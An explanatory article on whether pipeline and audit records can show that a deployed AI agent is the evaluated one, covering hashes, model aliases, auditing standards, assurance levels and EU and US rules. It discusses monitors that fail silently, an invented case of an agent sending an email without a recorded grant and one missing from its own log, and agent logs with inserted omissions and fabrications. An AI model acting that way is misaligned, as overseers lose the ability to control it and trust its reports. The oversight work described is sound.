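# Can Pipeline Records Show That the AI System in Production Is the One That Was Evaluated?

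## What a release sign-off claims

Software teams usually build a new version of a system, try it in a test environment, get someone's approval and then move it to production, the environment that serves real users. The automated steps that carry a version through this process are called a delivery pipeline, and each move from one environment to the next is called a promotion. Teams that ship AI systems work the same way, whether the system is a single language model or an agent, a program in which a model plans steps and calls tools such as a search engine or a refund service.

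The release pipeline produces two kinds of record. Evaluation results show how the system performed on a set of test tasks. A promotion record shows which build was promoted, which checks it passed, who approved it, when, and where it went. The sign-off assumption is that these records together justify running the system in production. This is reasonable for a program whose behavior depends only on its code, but an AI system's behavior also depends on things that can change while the code stays the same.

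### One release, from build to production

In *The Artifact Promotion Control Model*, Gavrilov and Ylli (2026) describe a release pipeline they built and run. It serves a conventional web application made up of a server program, web pages and a database. The pipeline is a useful baseline because any gaps in its records exist even without an AI model, which would add more.

An engineer starts a release by running one command on a workstation, which produces a zip file, the artifact, with a version number in its name. The team installs that file in a test environment, agrees in its development forum to release it, and uploads the same file to the production store. The upload triggers a script that installs the new version on two servers, one after the other.

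| Step | Record it leaves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Version number; hashes of the file | The machine and tools that produced it |
| Evaluation | A deployment to the test environment | Any test result tied to the file |
| Approval | A decision in the team's forum | Any check by the pipeline that the decision exists |
| Promotion | Script history and a log for each server | The uploader's identity; a check that this is the tested file |
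| Production | The version label that the platform reports | A comparison of the installed bytes with the tested ones |

The pipeline works well mechanically. Gavrilov and Ylli timed 31 production rollouts between 28 July and 3 September 2026, and each took between 352 and 411 seconds. But they conclude that the same bytes reach both environments only "by procedure", meaning that people follow the rule and no step verifies that they did.

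One of their faults involved a background worker on a separate server, outside the pipeline's reach. Until 19 August, the worker kept running the previous version's code after a release until someone restarted it. The promotion record for the zip file was accurate throughout, but it did not cover this part of the running system.

### Three claims behind one approval

A person who signs off a release based on pipeline records makes three claims. The first is identity, that the running system is the one the team evaluated. The second is authorization, that someone with the authority to approve that system did so based on the evaluation. The third is transfer, that the evaluation results carry over to real use.

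The claims can fail separately. If a manager approves an agent on Friday and the tests finish on Saturday, the right system may be running without proper authorization. If a team tests an agent on short, polite questions and then opens it to angry customers with billing disputes, the claims about identity and authorization can both be true while the test score predicts very little about how the agent will handle those customers.

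### What "the system" includes

Checking whether the system in production is the one that was evaluated first requires deciding which parts must be identical. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) lists seven components that jointly determine how an AI system behaves: source code, model version, instructions, retrieval configuration, tool definitions, runtime configuration and environment. Instructions are the standing text that sets the model's task, and retrieval is the lookup of documents that the model reads before it answers. Azarang calls the set the behavioral tuple; a plainer name is the system configuration.

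The items on the list can change independently. Someone can edit the instructions in a web console, or add a thousand pages to the document store, without touching the code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration, not just the model, as the unit that a team must be able to roll back, because an old model may need the old document index too. The scheme in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026) keeps each component as a series of immutable revisions, so every change creates a new revision.

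### Labels and hashes, aliases and snapshots

A record can refer to a component by a label or by a content hash. A label is a name or version number that people keep by convention, so it can stay the same when the component changes. A content hash, or digest, is a short value that a program computes from the bytes of a file or setting, and it changes when those bytes change.

Gavrilov and Ylli describe an attack of March 2025 that worked this way. The attackers took a build component that more than twenty thousand code repositories depended on and repointed its version tags to code that extracted secrets from the machines running it. Projects that referenced the component by tag got the malicious code, whereas a reference by hash would have kept pointing to the old code. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. Azarang reports an organization whose release manifest listed the wrong release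 name for twelve releases in a row, although every hash was correct.

A hash identifies bytes but doesn't prove who produced them; that requires a digital signature. In the pipeline above, whoever uploads the zip file also writes the hash beside it, so an intruder with that access could replace both.

For models that a customer reaches over the internet, the same distinction is between a snapshot, which is one fixed model version, and an alias, which is a name that the provider can point at successive snapshots. Customers can't tell from the spelling whether a name is a snapshot or an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a snapshot.

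Even a snapshot's name is only a label to the customer, who cannot hash weights held on the provider's servers. The customer has to rely on the provider's promise about what stays fixed, which may not cover the whole system. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for a given name but may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them, and warns that such updates occasionally alter behavior slightly. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports a larger change in its entry for 25 September, a fix for an image-encoding bug in two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations.

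### Four conditions on the path to production

Azarang expresses the sign-off as four conditions about the path from evaluation to deployment. He calls a promotion "justifiable" only when all four hold.

- Artifact continuity: the built package in production is exactly the one that the team evaluated. A comparison of hashes settles this; a matching build number does not.
- Behavioral continuity: the full system configuration that the team evaluated is the one now running. Identical code with a different model version fails.
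- Evidence continuity: the cited results describe that configuration and came from running it, not a predecessor.
- Authority continuity: the approval covers what the team deployed, in the right scope, from an entitled person, and in the right order relative to the evidence.

Artifact and behavioral continuity test whether the system in production is the one that was evaluated, while authority continuity tests whether its release was authorized. Both tests need evidence continuity, because without it no one can tell which system the results describe or what information the approver had.

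It is also easy to lose the link between an evaluation and the system it tested without noticing. In Azarang's motivating case, a pipeline had an evaluation suite and a gate that could block a release, but it let a promotion through even though the identity field was empty in all fourteen evidence records. The only remaining identifier named a runtime slot, and that name was the same for two different releases. The pipeline's own checks missed the fault; an outside tool found it, and it was repaired within the week. Outsiders cannot check the case because Azarang keeps the underlying material confidential, and a single case does not show how common the fault is. It does show that a gate can apply strict requirements to scores without checking which system they belong to.

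The authority condition is deliberately limited to comparing records of who approved what and when, so an approver can satisfy it without reading the results.

None of the four conditions tests transfer. The formal definition in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) makes it clear why. In slightly simplified notation, let $V(A,t)$ be the reward that agent $A$ earns on task $t$, let $D_{\mathrm{eval}}$ be the mix of tasks that the evaluation represents, and let $D_{\mathrm{dep}}$ be the mix that arrives in use. The discrepancy is

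$$\eta = \sup_{A}\,\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D_{\mathrm{dep}}}[V(A,t)]-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim D_{\mathrm{eval}}}[V(A,t)]\,\right|,$$

the largest gap between average reward in use and average reward under evaluation, taken over the current agent and every successor that might replace it. The same $A$ stands on both sides of the minus sign. Suppose an agent resolves 90% of refund questions and 50% of billing disputes. On a test set with four refund questions to each dispute it scores 82%. If live traffic is half and half, it resolves 70%. Every hash matches, and twelve points are gone.

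Teams therefore use live traffic, rather than the release record, to check whether evaluation results transfer to production. *Reshaping the SDLC* describes the usual methods, shadow deployment and canary release. In a shadow deployment, the candidate answers real requests but users never see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first.

In practice, a failure of transfer can be hard to tell from a failure of identity. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) calls a benchmark score a point-in-time snapshot because model weights update, prompt templates change, and data distributions evolve. The first two are changes to the system itself, while the third is a change in its environment.

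Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, encountered this problem with an agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers had scored 2,611 of its production interviews between March and August 2026. After correcting for how strict each reviewer was, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent's rated reliability changed materially even between the three deployments in its change log. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from these unlogged changes is as large as the biggest change they saw at a deployment. They call this estimate imprecise, and it rests on a few abrupt shifts. The cause could be settings kept outside the code repository or a vendor's update under an unchanged model name, and in either case the production system would no longer be the one that was evaluated. A change in the mix of candidates could also be the cause, since software and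 engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The change log covers only the repository, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

### What must match and what may differ

Test and production environments differ on purpose, so behavioral continuity cannot require every setting to match. A test copy of a support agent, for example, should not issue real refunds. Gavrilov and Ylli separate the artifact, which is byte-identical in every environment, from the data that belongs to one environment (passwords, database addresses, region names and feature switches). Each server fetches that data at deployment. If a team builds a password into the package instead, it breaks artifact identity, because the test and production packages then have different bytes.

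Azarang specifies which components of an AI system must match when it is promoted and which may differ, and he requires a team to declare this split in advance. The hashes of the source code, software dependencies, instructions and interface contracts must match, as must the runtime library versions and the settings that name the model, its location, the tenant and the guardrail policy. A mismatch in any of them blocks the promotion. The check reports differences in the environment's name, the configuration file's hash and any setting meant to vary, but they don't block the promotion. A tool without such a split either raises a false alarm at every promotion or compares nothing.

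Azarang's two lists don't show where every item belongs, so teams have to use judgment. Feature switches count as environment data for an ordinary web application, but a switch in an agent might turn on a tool or turn off a filter, and then it belongs with the components that must match. Azarang includes retrieval in the configuration but doesn't name it in either list. A team whose agent reads from a live document store therefore has to decide whether it is still the same system when the documents change.

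### A support agent on Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a company evaluates a customer-support agent on Monday morning. The agent's settings identify its model by an alias. The agent passes, and that afternoon the head of support, who is authorized to do so, approves the release. Early on Tuesday the provider points the alias at a new snapshot. At noon the pipeline confirms that the code hash matches Monday's and promotes the agent.

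Providers routinely move model names to different snapshots. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved the names `gpt-realtime-mini` and `gpt-audio-mini` to snapshots dated 15 December 2025.

Artifact continuity holds because the package is byte-for-byte identical. Behavioral continuity fails because the model version is part of the configuration and has changed. Evidence continuity also fails, since Monday's results came from the previous system. Authority continuity fails because the approver, though entitled to approve the release and acting after the evidence was produced, approved Monday's configuration and not Tuesday's. If she had expressly approved whatever the alias might resolve to, authority continuity could hold on paper, but the evidence would still be about a different system.

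Whether Monday's results transfer remains open. The new snapshot may well be better at the job. Nobody has measured it.

Everything in Tuesday's promotion record is true, including the hash, the passed tests, and who approved the release and when. Comparing the components that must match might not help either. If the setting that names the model contains the alias, its text is the same on both days, so the comparison passes even if the alias now points to a different snapshot. The check works only if the pipeline records which snapshot the alias pointed to during the evaluation and compares it with the one it points to at promotion.

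The company also could not settle the matter by rerunning the tests and comparing scores. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), seven runs of one unchanged agent on the same 18 questions passed between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria. Because scores can vary that much when nothing has changed, neither a similar score nor a lower one on Tuesday would show whether the model was the same.

The simple remedy is to call the model by its dated snapshot name instead of an alias. After the January change, OpenAI kept earlier snapshots available under dated names, so a customer could stay on the evaluated version and move after a fresh evaluation. Using an alias is a bigger problem once the agent is live. If the alias then moves to another snapshot, there is no promotion, so the pipeline runs no check and leaves no record.

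### The easy case

Azarang predicts that this apparatus adds nothing when the model is pinned, the prompts are in the repository with the code, the tools are static, and the system retrieves no documents at run time. No component can then change without a change to the source, so one hash of the source identifies the whole configuration. Ordinary build records, which tie a package to the source that produced it, are enough for such a system.

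A small classifier that ships with its own weights fits this description. So might a simple assistant that calls a hosted model by snapshot name, provided the company trusts the provider's account of what it serves under that name. Verifying that account requires other means, such as hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of the software it has loaded. For other systems, a team needs a hash over the whole configuration. It will probably have to build that record itself, since Azarang surveyed 47 delivery platforms and found none that produces one by default.

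Even in the easy case, someone has to check that the file going to production is the one that was tested. Gavrilov and Ylli had one file per release, a hash for each file, and no downloads at deployment, but their pipeline never made this check.

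## How auditors check that the deployed agent is the documented one

An auditor usually examines a release after the fact and from outside the team, so the evidence is whatever the pipeline and the running system recorded. Suppose the company with the support agent has told a customer, "The deployed agent is the one we documented." Before opening any log, the auditor has to find out which document, period and conversations this claim covers, and what would count as a mismatch.

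Auditors must have those answers before they start an assurance engagement, in which an independent practitioner tests a statement against criteria and reports a conclusion. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for such work outside financial statements, requires the practitioner to first determine that the criteria are suitable, which includes being relevant, complete and neutral. The practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. If either condition fails and the client can't fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless a law requires it.

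### Turning the statement into an auditable claim

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) adapts these preconditions to AI agents. A claim is auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it (which must be obtainable and have named writers), and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. For the support agent, an auditable claim might look like this:

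| What to fix | Entry for the support agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Release manifest 14: hashes of the code, instructions, tool definitions and approval gate, plus the model's dated snapshot name |
| Actions and period | Every customer conversation from 1 to 31 March |
| Records and writers | A run record for each conversation, from the agent's platform; a log of every call to the model, from a gateway that another team runs |
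| Decision rule | Contradicted if any conversation used another component; supported if both logs cover the same conversations and every identifier matches; otherwise undecidable |

For this claim, Zhao requires evidence from the run record. The record's identifiers for the model, the tool schemas versioned with it, and each control, such as an approval gate or execution policy, must match the versions in force. The settings file isn't enough, because only a run record shows what the agent did rather than what it could do. In the earlier example, a run record would reveal Tuesday's change of model only if it identified the snapshot used, so an auditor learns nothing new if the platform just copies the alias into each run record.

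A match between the deployed agent and its documentation also does not show that the documented release was evaluated. The company may have documented release 14 accurately but evaluated release 13. Zhao therefore requires separate evidence for the evaluation. The evaluation record must name the object evaluated and the version of the test tool, and someone must be able to repeat the run with those versions fixed. To conclude that the evaluated system is the one in production, an auditor must establish both that the deployed agent matches its documentation and that the documented release was evaluated. Even then, Zhao thinks an auditor cannot determine whether the evaluation result would transfer to a new deployment.

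Confirming that the deployed agent matches its documentation does not establish whether the documentation covers the controls around the model. A July 2026 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers templates for documenting datasets and models, but leaves entire systems to future work. A company could fill in the templates completely and still have no defined field for the approval gate that decides whether a refund goes through. The auditor would find that every documented component matches, but the gate could have changed.

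### Who wrote the record

Zhao explains why it matters who writes a record with a teaching case, in which the records are invented and no agent ran. In the case, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the file's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The agent keeps a log, an authorization server logs grants, and a mail gateway records every outgoing email.

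For one email in March, the three logs show the same recipient and hash, so that email met the policy. For a second, the agent recorded a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, has no grant. That email alone contradicts the claim that every email in March met the policy. For a third, the agent's log lists no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The verdict on that email is undecidable because the auditor can't tell whether a grant existed. Even without the second email, the lost log would have kept the auditor from supporting the claim for the month.

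The gateway also recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log listed three. The log was signed, and each entry included a hash of the one before it, so the auditor could verify every entry but could not use these checks to explain an email that had no entry. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, or a person may have used the same account.

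The international auditing standard ISA 315, as Zhao describes it, distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record). Signatures and hash chains help protect existing entries against later edits, but to test completeness, an auditor has to take entries from a source outside the company's books and trace them into the books.

Zhao proves the limit by comparing two possible histories with identical records, and the same argument applies to whether the deployed agent is the documented one. In one history, the support agent handles 10,000 conversations in March, all on the documented version. In the other, a forgotten server also handles 200 conversations on an older version without logging them. The log is the same in both, but the claim that every conversation ran on the documented version is true only in the first. An auditor who reads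 only this log and wants never to be wrong must therefore answer "undecidable" both times. Gavrilov and Ylli's background worker, which kept running old code after each release, was roughly this kind of forgotten server.

The proof assumes that the company may omit events but never invents them, and that independent writers record accurately. Real logs can be less reliable than this. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had inserted, while a log kept outside the program flagged all of them.

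Contradicting an identity claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. One authenticated conversation on the wrong version contradicts the claim, whereas supporting it requires evidence that would have revealed any such conversation. The gateway in the table shows how many calls the agent made and which model name it requested. But if the provider hosts the model, only the provider can record which snapshot answered, so no one at the company can produce an independent record of it. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits, so its cost and error rate are unknown.

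### Asking, reading and redoing

An auditor who wants to know which version is live can ask the release manager, read the release manifest, or recompute the hash of the installed package. Auditors call these inquiry, inspection and reperformance. Inquiry takes the least effort but provides the weakest evidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher of its two levels, the IAASB standard requires the practitioner to do more than ask the responsible staff when establishing that relevant controls are in place.

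Inquiry can mislead auditors mainly because people tend to answer from their knowledge of the procedure, not because they lie. An engineer on Gavrilov and Ylli's team could have told an auditor in good faith that the tested and production files were the same, although the pipeline had never compared them. Documents can mislead too. In Azarang's example, an auditor who read the mislabeled manifest would have reached the wrong conclusion, which recomputing the hash would have corrected.

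Records from outside the company need a further check if the company supplies them to the auditor. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies. In October 2025, PCAOB staff added examples of how to evaluate the reliability of external information that a company supplies in electronic form. A provider's notice about a model version raises a similar question when the auditor receives it as an export from the customer's system, because the customer could have altered it or left out a later notice that replaced it.

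### A control that exists and a control that works

An auditor can't recompute every hash for a company with hundreds of promotions, so will want to rely on the company's controls. A typical control automatically compares the package's hash with that of the tested package and blocks the promotion if they differ. The auditor can examine whether the control's design would catch a mismatch, whether the company has installed it, and whether it operated during the period. Under the IAASB standard, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance must obtain evidence that the control operated if the conclusion depends on it working, or if other tests can't provide enough evidence on their own.

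*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) shows how far a system's operation can differ from its design. Oswal and Cadeddu build a commercial control layer that permits or refuses the actions of AI agents. During development, one of its verifiers verified nothing for fifty days while its status showed ready. The layer also had a readiness check that could never turn negative and a catalogue of alerts that no program evaluated. They attribute all three faults to treating the absence of an error as proof that a component was healthy. A disconnected verifier produces no errors, so it had the same status as a working one.

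This is the vendor's own account, given in a single sentence. Oswal and Cadeddu don't explain what the verifier should have checked or how they noticed the fault, and the case can't show how common such faults are. It is still a good test of audit procedures, because a review of the verifier's design might have found nothing wrong, and a screenshot of its status page would have shown it installed and ready. Auditors need positive evidence that the verifier is operating, such as the number of items it compares each day or an alarm after they plant a mismatch. A count of zero would have revealed the fault on the first day. Azarang's release gate needed the same kind of test, since it accepted fourteen evidence records with an empty identity field.

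The distinction also helps a buyer who asks about a running agent and receives a SOC 2 report, which covers a supplier's controls, or a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. Whichever document it is, the buyer has to check whether its stated scope includes the agent, its version and the period, and whether a test compared the documented components with the ones running. Without such a test, the document may still be good evidence about how the supplier works, but the buyer needs other evidence that the running agent is the documented one.

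### Why records may be enough

A customer who demands proof for each of 10,000 conversations could be setting an unfair standard, because that is more than investors get from financial audits. No audit proves its conclusion, yet people rely on audits every day. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance accepts more risk, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error.

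Auditors also work by sampling. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021) describes them as accountants who examine the evidence behind financial statements "on a test basis". Sampling makes sense for software too. If the same control handles every promotion, a well-chosen sample of promotions is evidence about the rest. If an ordinary program can change only through a promotion, the sample is also evidence about the system that ran between promotions.

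Finally, a company that signs a false statement may be penalized. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It also prohibits the larger developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own safety framework. According to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*, violations carry civil penalties, but private parties have no right to sue under the law. With an independent auditor, a sample and a penalty for false statements, it may be reasonable to accept the promotion records without paying for technical checks on the running system.

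For the easy case of the previous section, with every component fixed in the source, this argument holds.

### Systems that change between audits

The argument is weaker for an agent whose components can change without a promotion. Suppose a company promotes its agent once a week and an auditor tests 25 of the year's 52 promotions. If two of the 52 shipped a package that nobody had evaluated, the sample has about a 74% chance of including at least one of them. But if both changes happened outside the pipeline, because the provider moved an alias and an employee edited the instructions in a web console, neither created a promotion record. The auditor could then test all 52 promotions and still miss both changes.

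The auditor could instead sample conversations and compare the component identifiers in their run records with the manifest. This can catch lasting changes. But if the wrong configuration ran for only two days of the year and traffic was even, a sample of 60 conversations would have about a 28% chance of including one from those days. Catching short-lived changes reliably requires an automatic comparison on every run.

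Oswal and Cadeddu describe the underlying problem as a trust decision that a company makes once, at deployment, and then relies on for every later request. After deployment, a dependency may update, or someone may rewrite the tool description that the model reads when deciding which tool to call. Their product doesn't yet check for such changes while an agent runs. If an attacker had replaced one of an agent's dependencies the day before, the product would still identify the agent, authorize its permitted actions and record them accurately.

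Liability doesn't ensure that companies notice changes to a deployed agent either. The Illinois prohibition exempts a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A penalty for false statements deters a company from lying about a change it knows of, but has less effect on a company that never noticed the change. Unless regulators came to regard failing to check for changes as unreasonable, the penalty wouldn't encourage companies to check.

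### Assurance levels and live certification

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for systems that change. By "configuration drift" they mean changes in instructions, filters, routing, retrieval or tool access that make an audit result outdated even though the model is the same. The same kind of problem arises when an auditor tests a staging setup and treats it as the production system without establishing that the two match. Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

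| Level | Duration | Main basis | How the auditor knows what is deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an interface; company statements | Largely from the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Internal records, interviews, a sample of evaluations run again | By checking, for example with statistical signatures of the models |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and decisions | Through continuous monitoring for changes |
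| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Methods meant to withstand deliberate deception | Through hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, among other means |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. An audit at that level can report carefully on a system without independent evidence that users receive the same one. AAL-2 adds the check on deployed models. They recommended it as a near-term goal for the leading companies and expected it to become feasible by the middle of 2026. They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. If investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

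Even AAL-2 rules out only some kinds of drift. A statistical signature can help show that the audited model is the deployed one, but the company could have changed a filter or a tool around it. At this level, auditors also assume that the parts they sampled are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest live certification, so that a conclusion does not remain in force after the system it describes has changed. Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway, and defines which changes are material. When a material change occurs, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed it. The support agent's certificate would have been flagged or downgraded on Tuesday morning, when the alias moved, so it could not have supported the noon promotion.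 Information security and aviation already use variants of this principle, but AI systems may change far more often, and the AI field has no agreed threshold for a material change.

Live certification also needs a detector for the change, and that detector can fail. With one like the fifty-day verifier, the certificate would have stayed valid because no alarm arrived. Brundage and colleagues mention time-limited validity as an alternative. Combining the two would be safer, because a certificate that expires unless a completed comparison renews it would lapse when the detector stops working.

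### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it goes further on audits than the earlier laws of California and New York. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. The audit requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. It does not apply to a company that only builds a support agent on someone else's model.

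Each year, such a developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

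The Illinois General Assembly did not require a test of whether users receive the model that the developer assessed. The developer could still include such a test in its own framework, which it must publish and follow. If the developer commits in the framework to comparing the deployed model with the assessed one, the auditor can check that commitment. The developer must also explain in the framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a new transparency report. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its own rule, but a change below that threshold requires no new report.

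The yearly schedule suits some of this work better than the rest. Brundage and colleagues recommend annual or semiannual reviews for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and continuous monitoring for configuration and the behavior of the public interface. But the Illinois report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed, so unless the developer redacts that passage, readers of the first reports will be able to see whether an auditor examined the served model or only the records about it.

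## When a changed system still counts as the assessed one

Illinois lets each developer write its own rule for when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. When a system must be assessed before sale, the law needs a firmer rule, because otherwise nobody can tell when the assessment stops applying. The EU's AI Act and US medical device regulations both set one, and neither requires the running system to be identical to the assessed one.

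### Substantial modification under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for listed uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Before putting such a system on the market, a company (here called the provider) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current user simply keeps using the modified system.

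Article 3(23) defines the term, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) analyzes it. CERRE is a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series. A change made after release is substantial if it meets two conditions. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. In short:

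$$\text{substantial} = \text{unplanned} \wedge (\text{affects compliance} \vee \text{changes purpose}).$$

A changed system keeps its assessment if the provider planned the change, or if the change affects neither compliance nor purpose. Comparing hashes can't establish whether a system still counts as the assessed one, because a retrained model with entirely new weights may keep its assessment, and an untouched one may lose it if someone puts it to a new use.

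The European Commission's *Recital 128* is worded slightly more broadly. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. Recitals help interpret a law but don't have the force of its articles, so it is unclear whether a possible effect is enough. This matters most to a provider that hasn't yet tested an update.

No provider has had to apply the test yet, because the amending regulation described in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

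### Who makes the assessment, and who repeats it

For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. The alternative involves a notified body, an outside organization that a member state has designated to assess products. Providers of biometric systems may choose either procedure if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the law that covers the product. The recent amendments adjust this last procedure and temporarily allow some existing notified bodies to assess high-risk AI (Council of the EU, 2026, recital 18).

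Under internal control, a company that sells a hiring tool assesses the tool itself, decides whether an update is substantial and, if it is, assesses the tool again. No outsider has to be involved at any step. The company also decides at the start how broadly to describe the system and its planned changes. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, since with a broad description, fewer later changes need a new assessment.

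Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer doing a new assessment can reuse tests and documents for aspects that the modification doesn't affect. To do this, a provider has to know which version each test covered and which aspects the change affected.

### Updates to a hiring tool

CERRE illustrates the test with an invented retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance data, and add a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, CERRE thinks they are likely to be substantial. Because the retailer made them, it would then become the provider of the modified system and take on a provider's duties.

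Smaller changes are harder to classify:

| Change | What makes it uncertain |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the system for all its job openings | It affects more people, though nobody changed the software |
| Staff retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications | Performance may shift between demographic groups |
| Staff adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off | Risk may shift with the same code and training data |
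| The vendor swaps the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly, while the purpose stays the same |

A comparison of the full system configuration would flag the retrained model, the new settings and the swapped model. It would miss the wider use, and the retailer still wouldn't know which of the flagged changes needed a new assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on that question. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not need a new assessment, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does.

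### Planning the change in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each. The plan has three parts:

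- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria fixed beforehand, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

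In a hypothetical case from CERRE, a hospital program estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. Its provider follows a plan declared in advance and recalibrates the model on a larger, more recent group of patients, and accuracy improves for elderly patients. An FDA plan for this program could permit recalibration on new patients from the same population and require that the updated model still identify a stated share of high-risk patients in a fixed test set. An update that failed this requirement would be outside the plan, even though the plan permits recalibration.

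The plan can miss effects on other systems if it considers only the program itself. In CERRE's case, a second system watches patients on the ward after surgery and uses the first program's risk class to set its alarm. Low-risk patients get looser thresholds so that nurses hear fewer false alarms. After the recalibration, the same risk class describes a different group of patients, and the ward system may perform worse although nobody has changed it. Yet neither system, judged on its own, has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. This is a good reason to test planned updates in the setup where hospitals use them. Under the European Commission's *Recital 155*, providers should analyze interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, as part of monitoring after release.

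### The same system, or a permitted successor

Azarang's condition of behavioral continuity fails whenever the model version changes, even when a regulator has approved the change in advance. A change plan instead supports the claim that the running system was derived from the assessed one through permitted changes and passed the required tests at each step.

This claim suits systems that need regular updates, but it takes more records to support. An auditor would need the plan in force at the time, the test results for every update, and hashes that tie those results to the version released. With only the original evaluation and the latest approval, the auditor could not tell whether every update in between had been tested. The support agent from the earlier sections would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but its update would not have met a plan like the FDA's. Even if the company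 had planned for its model alias to move to a new snapshot, such a plan would have required tests of that snapshot before Tuesday's promotion, and nobody ran them.

The two regimes also differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the first planned change. For most uses listed in the AI Act, the provider sets the limits and assesses its own system against them, so an authority's investigation may be the first outside check on an overly permissive plan.

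### Logs and monitoring after release

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, partly to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. But as Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A provider still has to decide whether to log the exact snapshot that produced each output.

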